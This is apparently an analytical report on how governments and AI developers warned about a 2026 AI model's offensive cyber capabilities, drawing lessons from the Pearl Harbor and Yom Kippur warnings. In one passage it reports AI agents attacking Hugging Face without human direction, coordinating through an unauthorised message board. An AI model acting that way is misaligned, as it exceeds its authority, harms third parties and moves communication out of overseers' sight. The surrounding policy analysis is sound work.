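Anthropic was warning a government that was trying to stop using its products. In contract talks early in the year, the Defense Department had demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered the government to stop using its products. A judge blocked the designation in March, but the litigation continued.

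The dispute made Mythos an awkward subject for officials. Several people declined to discuss it with Axios because of the court case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had to meet the White House chief of staff and Bessent in April, partly to work out how departments other than the Pentagon could deal with the model.

The dispute clearly didn't block all access, since the NSA got the model even though it belongs to the Defense Department. CAISI was reportedly testing it as well. So the dispute can't fully explain why CISA didn't get the model, and Axios couldn't determine whether the agency's own turmoil was to blame. Plausibly, an agency with a strong need and enough staff could get access despite the politics, while a weakened one had to wait, though nobody involved has confirmed this.

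### Responses outside Washington

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security examined Mythos and predicted upheaval in how organisations handle vulnerabilities. British intelligence officials had access to the model through UK AISI. At the CYBERUK conference in 2026, the British government announced £90 million for digital defences, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). The money was new, but the announcement came with a warning about attacks by hostile states, so crediting the funding to Mythos would be hard to justify.

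California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), part of the state's Office of Emergency Services, published a six-page "awareness bulletin" three weeks after the launch. The bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), misdates the launch by a week but is one of the more practical documents of the spring. It advises public bodies to immediately require multi-factor authentication, change default passwords and take unnecessary administrative pages off the public internet. It also advises them to spend the next 30 to 90 days patching critical flaws faster and dividing up their networks so that an intruder can't move around easily.

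The centre acknowledged that public bodies would find its advice hard to follow. It said that they often get resources slowly, and that they take a long time to patch because shutting down their systems can have serious public consequences.

### Briefings in May and the first results

Anthropic was still briefing the government a month after the launch. It met federal agencies' chief information officers on May 7 and 8, and its executives briefed the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*. The chief information officers run the government's computer systems, so they could have acted on what they heard, but the article doesn't mention any work that followed.

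The May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) has the most detailed results of the episode. Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Some companies fixed theirs quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with over five times its usual number of patches.

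Open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain, fared much worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos reported 6,202 flaws that it rated serious. People at outside security companies, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws and had another 827 left to report. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14%.

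Anthropic gave three reasons for the low figure. Maintainers were early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public, some had probably issued patches without announcing them, and many were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The company also said that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably excludes flaws that are still unpatched, so the typical wait is likely longer.

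The Cloud Security Alliance counted flaws of every severity and got a lower rate, with confirmed patches for 97 of 1,596, or about 6%. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic hadn't released enough detail for outsiders to understand why. He is right that outsiders can't check most of the results. Still, a company trying to exaggerate its success would be unlikely to publish a figure of 75 out of 530.

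In three weeks, business customers of another Anthropic tool used a weaker public model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Like Mozilla, and unlike the volunteers, they were mostly repairing their own code, with paid staff and no need to persuade a stranger to act. This suggests that money for maintainers might have prevented more harm in the spring than a better model for finding flaws. A patch also protects only those who install it, and Anthropic's figures don't include installations.

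### The order and the restrictions of June

On June 2, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. These included organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors largely missing from the first group. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model, so they still had to wait after June 2. Small operators would presumably find the requirements hardest to meet.

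Trump signed his executive order on the same day. He had postponed an earlier version because he worried it might hold back AI innovation, and the version he signed gave the government a smaller role. In Axios' *AI+ Government*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, warned that policy and implementation could diverge because experts had left the government and the president might change his mind again.

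The export controls of June 12 required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had just widely released Fable, a limited version of Mythos. In response to the controls, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers until around the start of July.

Keeping a dangerous model from attackers can be a form of preparation, and the government had raised a potential security issue with Anthropic. But the shutdown also took the models away from American security teams. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders protested in a letter that Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that many of the signers already used other models for this. If so, attackers could use other models too, and the shutdown did little to delay them. It is unclear whether Glasswing partners kept the older Mythos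 Preview while the newer models were shut down.

On June 22, 76 days after Anthropic's announcement, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a joint call to action to leaders of organisations (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agency heads wrote that AI would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". This was a strategic warning, and its main value may have been in helping security managers get funding from their boards.

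### CISA's audits and the July coordination group

By July 6 CISA had gained access to Mythos, and its Attack Surface Evaluation team, which tests security across the government, was using the model to scan government code, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). Two sources said the team had found many vulnerabilities but did not give a number or say how severe they were. Reuters, which first reported the story, couldn't establish how much code the team had scanned.

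CISA therefore went from having no access to doing useful work in eleven weeks or less, a tolerable pace for an agency short of staff and caught up in a political dispute. But the scans covered the government's own software, so a private water utility would benefit only if it used the same code or if CISA passed on what it learned.

The clearinghouse required by the June order was meant to help with that. The government launched it on July 14 as Gold Eagle (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). One aim was to keep its members from scanning the same software twice (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). Cairncross wouldn't say which developers had joined.

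Officials worked with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute to build a platform for reporting flaws, and planned to use Mythos and other models to find more, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and prioritizing vulnerabilities, but gave no count of reports or patches. The day after the launch, CISA, the NSA and agencies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published guidance on handling vulnerability reports, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

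The White House's statement describes Gold Eagle as using the government's "existing authorities and resources", which implies no new budget. That may be enough to receive reports but not to repair widely used software. In 2021 a single flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used inside many other programs, required months of coordination by CISA and industry, and Gold Eagle may have to deal with many serious flaws at once.

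### The August letter and offers of help

In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human directing them. Hugging Face traced about 17,600 of the agents' actions between July 9 and 13, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. An independent assessment found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26.

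The companies published their open letter the next day. Google and Perplexity signed it alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026). The letter, which OpenAI posted under the title *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, proposed principles for a collective response but contained no deadlines or binding commitments. In it, the developers repeated to the public, in broader terms, what they had been telling officials since the spring.

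A week later OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* offered tools to people who defend computer systems. On October 6 Anthropic gave more security professionals access to its advanced cyber capabilities, at three levels. Both count as organisation until there is some record of how recipients used them.

By autumn, the published totals of new resources were modest. Glasswing had invited about 200 organisations, while Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. However, Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect over 100 million people. The public announcements give no figure for specialists hired under the White House order, and the clearest American staffing figure is still CISA's loss of more than a third of its workforce.

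### The rise in attacks in the autumn

On November 3 Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. By then defenders were fixing more flaws. He said that major technology companies were repairing hundreds in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts hadn't yet seen a matching increase in exploitation.

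Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because the earlier one compared attacks with the surge in newly found vulnerabilities, and incident reports take time to arrive. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that private security companies were tracking the rise too.

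The attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets an AI model run hacking tools with little supervision. Security professionals had built these frameworks to test their own defences. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. Attackers paired them with cheap open models or bought access from illegal resellers, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The frameworks worked quickly and searched exhaustively, but they were noisy and so fairly easy to detect.

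The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness in these attacks, a point it makes in the title of *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). It said that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen. But a forgotten key or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes.

This is fairly strong evidence that many organisations hadn't done basic security work. California's bulletin had recommended much of that work in April, when it was already old advice. A more detailed description of Mythos would have done little to help a company that still used default passwords. The evidence is weaker on the warning's overall effect, because the NCSC learns mainly about attacks that caused trouble. An organisation that read a warning in June, closed its exposed connections and had no serious incidents that autumn wouldn't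 appear in the count. Attacks can also increase while defences improve, if there are enough new attackers.

We also can't tell from the attacks whether Glasswing worked. Attackers may have relied on familiar weaknesses because the partners had already repaired the hidden ones, because no model available to the attackers was good enough to find hidden flaws, or because easier ways in were still open. All three explanations predict much the same pattern of attacks in the autumn, but only the first would be a success for Glasswing. If Anthropic's estimate of six to twelve months was right, the period in which many companies would have models like Mythos was only just beginning in December. On December 1, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that newer models had changed the risk for all organisations.

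A better test would compare organisations that received Mythos with similar ones that didn't, and count how many installed the resulting patches and how many suffered break-ins. This comparison would be imperfect, because Anthropic chose partners able to meet its security requirements, and they would probably have done better anyway. The expansion in June offers a somewhat fairer comparison, between utilities that received access early and those that qualified but had to wait. Anthropic would know which utilities these were, but would need their records to find out what they had fixed.

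## What a warning must say for someone to act on it

On November 27, 1941, ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the Navy and War Departments each sent a warning to a senior commander in Hawaii. Both commanders acted on the warnings, but they prepared for the wrong dangers, and the wording was a major reason.

### Two messages to Hawaii

Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the Navy, began his message to Admiral Husband Kimmel, commander of the Pacific Fleet, with "This despatch is to be considered a war warning". Stark expected Japan to move within days and listed the likely targets: the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo, all thousands of miles west of Hawaii. He told Kimmel to make "an appropriate defensive deployment" to prepare for his tasks under the Navy's war plan, which included raiding the Japanese-held Marshall Islands. Kimmel ordered attacks on any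 submarine found near the base and sent aircraft to reinforce outlying islands. He did not begin long-range air searches around Hawaii, because he thought he had too few planes.

Lieutenant General Walter Short, whose troops had to defend the fleet in harbour, received his message, sent in the name of the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall. It warned that hostile action was "possible at any moment" and ordered "such reconnaissance and other measures as you deem necessary". It also told Short to avoid alarming civilians, let Japan commit the first overt act, inform as few officers as possible, and report what he had done.

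The message did not mention an air raid, and distant reconnaissance from Hawaii was the Navy's job. Short had three levels of alert: the lowest dealt with sabotage, the next added attack from the air and sea, and the highest prepared for invasion. He chose the lowest. More than a third of Hawaii's residents were of Japanese descent, and he had long feared sabotage by some of them. Army intelligence warned his staff about subversion the same day, which can only have encouraged him. He had his aircraft parked close together so that a few guards could watch them, which also made them easy to bomb.

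Short replied, "Report Department alerted to prevent sabotage. Liaison with the Navy." Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, initialled the reply, and so did General Leonard Gerow, the head of war plans. Gerow later explained that he had taken it for an answer to a different message, about sabotage. The reply showed that Hawaii was guarding against the wrong thing, but nobody at the War Department wrote back in the nine days before the attack, which killed 2,403 Americans. During that time, Kimmel assumed that the Army was on full alert, and Short assumed that the Navy was flying patrols.

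The Army had sent a much better message the year before. In June 1940 Marshall ordered Short's predecessor, General Charles Herron, to alert his whole defensive organisation "to deal with possible trans-Pacific raid". Marshall gave no reason and no estimate of how likely a raid was. Herron put his guns in the field with live ammunition and stayed on alert for weeks. No raid came, so nobody knows how well his defence would have worked, but he prepared for the right kind of attack with less information than Short had.

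### Signals, noise and specific warning

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked why American officials, who were reading Japan's diplomatic cables, didn't see the attack coming. She called a piece of evidence that points to a particular danger a signal, and the irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it noise. In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. This was a signal, but Tokyo was also asking about ships in Manila, Panama and ports on the American west coast, and other evidence pointed to attacks on Siberia or Southeast Asia. Wohlstetter argued that a signal becomes obvious only after the event, when everyone knows which evidence to ignore.

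The historian David Kahn later objected that there were hardly any signals, since no intercepted message mentioned a raid on Pearl Harbor. Either account explains why Stark couldn't name Oahu as a target, but not why nobody told Short which kinds of attack to prepare for, as Marshall had told Herron.

Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, argued in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) that a warning prevents an attack when it is specific and tactical and leaders are receptive to it. He thought broad strategic warning was rarely enough. Dahl compared failures with successes. Most earlier writers had studied only failures, which makes it hard to know what would have made the difference, because a factor common in failures may be just as common in successes.

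Dahl's main example of a military success is the Battle of Midway, six months after Pearl Harbor. Navy codebreakers had learned that Japan planned to attack a place it called "AF". To check that this was Midway, they had the base there send an unencrypted report that its water plant had broken down, then read a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. The fleet's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, gave Admiral Chester Nimitz a date, bearing and distance for the approaching carriers, and was very nearly right. Nimitz believed him and had his own carriers waiting. Dahl also compared the 1998 embassy bombings and the September 11 attacks with a plot against New York landmarks that the FBI stopped in 1993 with the help of an informant inside the group. In a 2011 article, he examined 176 plots against American targets that had failed or been foiled, and found that many were stopped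 through informants, police work and tips from the public.

There are good objections to this. In 1987 Ariel Levite had compared Pearl Harbor with Midway, and Richard Betts replied that the comparison was unfair because the United States was at war by then and nobody needed persuading that Japan might attack. Receptiveness is also hard to measure separately from the result, since the best evidence that a leader was receptive is usually that he acted. Lists of foiled plots include some that would have failed anyway. Perhaps most important, tactical warning often depends on earlier strategic warning. The Navy had codebreakers in Hawaii because it had worried about Japan for years.

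So Dahl probably undervalues strategic warning, but the objections only slightly weaken his claim that specific warnings are easier to act on. Developers' notices are usually more exact about the method of an attack than its timing, but they can still be specific enough to act on. For example, a hospital can install a patch without knowing when criminals will attack.

### Instructions without a cause

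The report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the US government about weak cryptography was presumably very specific, but the NSA (2026) named no algorithm when it publicly announced the discoveries on December 2.

Its accompanying technical advisory was much more definite about what to do. The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) summarises its six steps, which in plain terms are:

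1. List the cryptography that each system uses.
2. Configure secure web connections to refuse weaker options.
3. Set up new certificate authorities, the services that vouch for the identity of machines and software.
4. Reissue certificates and re-sign software using them.
5. Update firmware, the basic software built into devices.
6. Sort out what nobody can fix, and watch it closely.

An operator could start the first two actions the same day. The fourth has to wait for the third, and completing the whole list takes months to years. The R Street Institute complained that this timeline did not fit a headline about an "immediate transition", and that an operator who tried to finish immediately, instead of starting immediately, would cause outages. The NSA made the problem slightly worse with a press release that gave a different list of six actions, mostly about planning and purchasing, followed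 by a list of three.

*Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out that the agencies withheld which algorithms the discoveries affect, how much security those algorithms have lost and what an attack would cost. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI explained that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, and that the companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods, have restricted access to the findings and have added safeguards to stop their models helping anyone develop similar attacks. They are evidently being this careful because a software company can often fix a flaw before publishing the details, but nobody can repair a mathematical weakness, and replacing an algorithm across the internet takes far longer than learning from a paper how to break it.

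The companies also explained that the new standards are unaffected because they rest on different mathematics. NIST, the US standards agency, had expressed confidence in those standards late on December 3. But according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), it did so on a page it hadn't linked from its home or news pages, and it seemed to be discussing Anthropic's published research, not the secret findings.

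### What experts made of it

Most secure web traffic relies on RSA or elliptic curves, two families of methods for agreeing on secret keys and checking signatures. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains widely used cryptographic software, tried to work out which was vulnerable. The NSA had told operators to look particularly for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Those other curves include the 256-bit ones that most websites use. The NSA still accepted RSA as a stopgap. Valsorda concluded that the 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

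Hurst read the same list and was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred P-384 and large RSA keys. If the agency would have printed the same list with or without a new attack, the list isn't evidence either way. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, added that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so leaving another off the list doesn't imply that it is insecure. Valsorda's other evidence was that the NSA had dropped its long-standing opposition to a hybrid method that combines an old curve with a new algorithm, which suggests the agency is in a hurry. Soghoian also reports that Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, was broken, although cryptographers use "broken" even for attacks that still take great resources to carry out. On balance Valsorda is probably right about the curves, but an operator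 shouldn't have to choose equipment by inferring attacks from clues like these.

Other people who might have known something gave conflicting advice. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem affected "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" (quoted at length in Ma (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the move a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Someone replacing a certificate that week could reasonably conclude from Valsorda that a large RSA key would do for now, and from Prince that it might not.

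The official denial of an "immediate and widespread threat" didn't help as much as it should have. Valsorda pointed out that an attack could be immediate without being widespread, if only a few organisations could afford it. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) said the government saw no immediate threat "but its own NSA disagrees", even though the NSA had put its name to both statements. Garrett found people reading the advisory as "All cryptography is broken", "Everything is fine" and "It depends". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the week's conflicting warnings had rattled markets by December 5.

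### How far instructions can replace an explanation

Despite the secrecy, the NSA's instructions told people most of what they needed to know to act. Valsorda and Hurst agreed on the next steps even though they disagreed about the cause. The R Street Institute thought the steps would be the same however serious the discovery was. Eight large technology companies endorsed the government's guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), also without explaining the cause.

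This worked because a replacement already existed and was the right response to almost any cause. If the companies had instead found a weakness in the new standards, "move to the new standards" would have been bad advice, and officials would have had to reveal much more to give good advice.

The instructions helped far less with how fast to move. In June the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) had already told federal agencies to remove as much of the risk as feasible by the end of 2030. Britain's NCSC responded to the December advisory by pointing to its existing timetable, with the most important work due by the start of 2031 and a "measured approach" for most users. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weakness is, are aiming for the first half of 2027, and earlier for their critical systems. A hospital choosing between 2027 and 2031 is deciding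 how much money to spend and how many outages to risk, and it can't decide sensibly without some idea of how bad the weakness is. The companies' early deadlines are perhaps the best public evidence of its severity, though the companies have far more engineers than a hospital does.

More exact instructions would also have revealed more to hostile governments. If Valsorda's reading is correct, those governments can make the same deduction from the list and now have a good idea where to look. Officials can hide the cause by repeating standing guidance, but operators have heard that guidance for years and may not hurry.

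Officials could have included more in the first announcement with almost no risk of helping an attacker. They could have said plainly that the discoveries didn't affect the new standards. They could also have given separate target dates for military networks, for hospitals and banks, and for everyone else, and said which events would bring those dates forward.

### The contents of a usable notice

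The cases suggest seven things that a recipient needs. Neither of the warnings in the table supplied them all.

| What the recipient needs | Army message to Short, November 1941 | Public warning about cryptography, December 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The capability shown | Possible "hostile action", of no stated kind | Discoveries that affect some cryptography in use |
| The test and its limits | Nothing on the evidence beyond failed talks | Withheld |
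| The systems exposed | None named | No affected algorithm named, but a list of what to look for |
| Who could gain the capability, and when | Japan, "at any moment" | Adversaries already collecting encrypted data, with no date for an attack |
| Confidence | Japan's next move "unpredictable" | A "significant threat", but not an "immediate and widespread" one |
| First steps | Whatever Short thought necessary | Six steps |
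| What would change the assessment | Nothing | Nothing |

A warning should describe a capability by saying what the model did. "Took control of a mail server without help" is more useful to a security manager than "critical cyber capability", because developers define their risk levels in their own policies. Stating the model's limits is just as important. When the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos couldn't reliably attack hardened networks by itself, a well-defended bank and a small clinic could draw quite different conclusions about their own risk.

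The writer has to be careful about what the list of exposed systems leaves out. Stark's list of targets was meant to help, but Kimmel's base wasn't on it, and he could easily take the omission as reassurance. A developer that tested three products out of fifty should say that it didn't test the other forty-seven.

Estimates of who could gain the capability will be rough. Anthropic's guess that others would match Mythos in six to twelve months was still useful, because a utility could compare it with its maintenance schedule. An estimate should distinguish between a rival developer gaining the capability and a model with the capability that anyone can download, since criminals can use a downloadable model without asking permission.

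A warning should state confidence in numbers, because people can mean very different odds by the same phrase. In 1951 American intelligence analysts described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A developer should also give separate probabilities that the finding is real and that someone will use it to do harm, because it may be nearly certain of the first and mostly guessing about the second. Whether recipients believe the figures depends partly on the developer's record.

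A warning should give a default first action rather than leave everything to the recipient's judgement, as "appropriate" and "as you deem necessary" did in 1941. Operators know their own systems better than a developer does, so the warning should also give an alternative for those who can't take the default. It should also state what would make the danger more or less urgent. Otherwise, recipients can't tell whether silence in the following months is good news.

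Kolt and colleagues supply much of the first half of such a notice. Their cybersecurity checklist asks for the results of penetration tests and capability evaluations, and for evidence that a model can find and exploit flaws, write malware or compromise "cryptographic systems or protocols". That last item closely matches the December finding, which came two years later. They also want developers to report near misses. But their list covers only the developer's own mitigations, such as access controls on the model and safeguards against misuse. It doesn't include what a hospital should do, which a notice to operators would need.

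They also propose differential disclosure, in which a developer gives sensitive details to some recipients and not to others, even within government. If the cause of a warning must stay secret, a few officials and the affected manufacturers could receive the full notice, while operators receive a shorter version that omits the method. Both versions should give the same first steps and the same estimates of confidence, or recipients who compare them will trust neither.

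Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results might lead some developers to test less rigorously. Asking developers to state the limits of their tests reduces this problem a little, because officials could at least see when a test was shallow.

### A vague notice rewritten

Suppose that a developer finds its new model can break into equipment that water companies use, and sends them this:

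> Our latest model is significantly better at offensive cyber operations. Sophisticated actors could soon misuse comparable systems to attack critical infrastructure. Operators should remain vigilant and review their security.

A water company could agree with every word and change nothing. A usable version, with an invented product and invented figures, might read:

> This warning, dated January 18, 2027, is for water companies that use the Tarn R4 remote-access gateway. This month our unreleased model took control of a Tarn R4 over the internet in 14 of 20 attempts, without human help. The gateway ran software version 5.1, its administration page was open to the internet, and nobody was defending the test network. We did not test other gateways or whether the model could go on to control pumps or chemical dosing. You are exposed if you run version 5.2 or earlier and people outside your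 network can reach the administration page. We are almost certain that the flaw is real, and the manufacturer has confirmed it and fixed it in version 5.3. Our rough guess is that there is about a one in four chance that criminals will exploit it before July. We know of no other model that can do this, and we will not release ours before March 1. We expect another developer to have a comparable model in four to nine months, and a downloadable one may follow within a year. Close the administration page to the internet today, and install version 5.3 by February 1. If you can't install it by then, switch off remote access except when an engineer is using it. We will write again within 24 hours if anyone exploits the flaw, if a downloadable model repeats our result, or if version 5.3 turns out not to fix it. If any of these happens, disconnect every gateway that is still exposed. Please reply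 by January 25 with the version you run and the steps you have taken.

The developer doesn't need to be precise about everything. With only 20 attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%, but a water company should close the page at either rate. The estimate of four to nine months matters more, because a company that can't install the update until its summer shutdown needs to know whether that is too late.

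Naming the product gives attackers a hint, but a small one here, because the manufacturer has already published a fix and attackers can compare the old software with the new. If there were no fix, the developer should go to the manufacturer first, and might tell water companies only to close the page. Either way, it needs the manufacturer's help to know which versions are vulnerable. Someone also has to read the replies. If a company answers that it has reminded staff to choose stronger passwords, it has misunderstood the notice as badly as Short misunderstood his, and there is still time to correct it.

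## Why warnings are doubted

A water company's managers might not believe a notice even if it were as exact as the one about the invented Tarn gateway. It might contradict something they are sure of, they might have acted on an earlier warning that came to nothing, or they might suspect that the developer is really trying to sell something. The best-documented case of people holding to a settled belief despite good evidence comes from Israel in 1973. That case also includes a costly alert that many people later took for a false alarm.

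### The Concept

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about two in the afternoon on October 6, 1973, which was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Israel drove both armies back within three weeks but lost more than 2,000 people. Its military intelligence had reported most of the preparations for the attack, yet until that morning it considered war unlikely.

The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry, blamed what it called "the conception", now usually called the Concept. This was the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and cripple its airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Egypt did not yet have the aircraft, so on this view war could not be close.

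Israel's belief that Egypt was unlikely to attack began as a reasonable inference. According to *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War* (Ben-Zvi, 1995), Israel had good evidence from 1971 and 1972 that Egypt's own generals thought an attack without adequate air defences could end in disaster. In 1973 new Soviet weapons arrived, and the generals planned a smaller attack in which they would cross the Suez Canal and stop within range of their own anti-aircraft missiles. This made long-range bombers much less important. Israeli intelligence recorded the arrival of the missiles but did not change its conclusion.

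Analysts who accepted the Concept could find an innocent explanation for almost any Egyptian move. On September 29 they noticed that an Egyptian exercise involved whole divisions and the largest stockpile of ammunition yet reported. On October 1 observers on the canal saw Egyptian troops clearing their own minefields and bringing up bridging equipment. Military intelligence still called the activity an exercise. Its director, Major General Eli Zeira, later pointed out that Egypt had massed troops in 1971, in 1972 and in May 1973 without attacking. He testified that an officer who sees this for the fourth time takes it as "data of a drill" (The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*).

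Zeira had real evidence for his argument, since all three earlier alarms had been false. But he treated all four build-ups as the same, when Israel needed to ask what it would see before a war that it wouldn't see before a drill. An army has little reason to clear its own minefields for a drill, for example. On October 1 and 3, an intelligence lieutenant in Southern Command sent his superior reports on Egypt's war preparations, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Keinon reported in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that another intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack.

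Zeira finally changed his mind after a warning from Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian presidential aide who spied for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency. Marwan had warned on October 1 that war was coming, and he warned again the night before the attack. At 4.30 in the morning Zeira told the army that war would start at 18.00. It started at 14.00, which left Israel less than ten hours to call up its reserves.

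Zeira had also promised the army that he would always be able to warn it in time for an orderly call-up. The commission found no grounds for the promise, but the army had relied on it so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone. The promise made each ambiguous sign easier to dismiss, because everyone expected a clearer one later. A hospital makes the same mistake if it ignores a developer's notice because it assumes CISA will call if the threat becomes serious.

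Ben-Zvi thinks the Concept explains less than most people suppose. By late September the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, feared a Syrian attack on the Golan Heights, and the army raised its tanks there from 70 to 188 by October 5. That day the chief of staff, David Elazar, put the regular army on high alert despite Zeira's estimate, according to INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*. On this reading, several leaders came to believe an attack was likely but did not believe it could do much damage before the reserves arrived. This is probably the more common kind of doubt among operators today. A utility's managers can accept that criminals will use AI and still assume their backups will be enough.

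### The war that didn't come in May

In April and May 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Elazar, the chief of staff, and Dayan, the defense minister, prepared for war at considerable expense, while Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought it unlikely. No attack came, and Zeira's reputation rose. Betts reports in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that Israeli commanders thought an attack more likely in May than they did in October. After being wrong in May, Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers.

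Historians disagree about why nothing happened. Many Israelis believed that their preparations had deterred Egypt. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020) says that Soviet pressure had delayed the war. Yoav Gelber, in *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), uses minutes of government and general staff meetings to argue that neither body thought war was imminent that spring, and that the army called up reservists for the Independence Day parade. He adds that the government correctly told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer.

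If deterrence or Soviet pressure stopped the attack, Zeira was right about the outcome for the wrong reason. But a correct forecast doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it was sound. Betts cites Avi Shlaim's observation that if analysts predict an attack and the enemy cancels it because he has lost the advantage of surprise, the prediction turns out false and discredits the people who made it. Betts also repeats a story about a researcher at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950 who denied every prediction of war his colleagues brought him and said he "was only wrong twice."

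A warning that leads people to prepare can look false because they prepared. If every water company updates its Tarn gateways and no attack follows, a finance director may reasonably ask what the money was for. AI developers have one advantage over Elazar, because someone can install the old software in a laboratory and check whether the model still breaks in. This test can confirm the capability years later, even if nobody ever used it, but it can't show whether criminals would have attacked.

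### Blaming people and blaming the system

The Agranat Commission heard 58 witnesses and published its first findings on April 1, 1974. It recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's head of research. It cleared Dayan of personal responsibility and praised the prime minister, Golda Meir, for ordering full mobilisation on the morning of the war. Elazar protested that the commission had judged him and Dayan by different criteria, according to the Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*. Meir resigned that month.

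The commission also objected that only military intelligence evaluated the evidence, so ministers received a single estimate. On the day before the war, five of military intelligence's six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. The people reading the official estimate of "low probability" didn't know this.

Proposals after the war included an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the Foreign Ministry and more independence for civilian agencies. Military intelligence also set up a small unit to argue against its conclusions. Betts was sceptical, noting that the United States already had an equivalent of each of the main proposals and that the attack had surprised Washington too.

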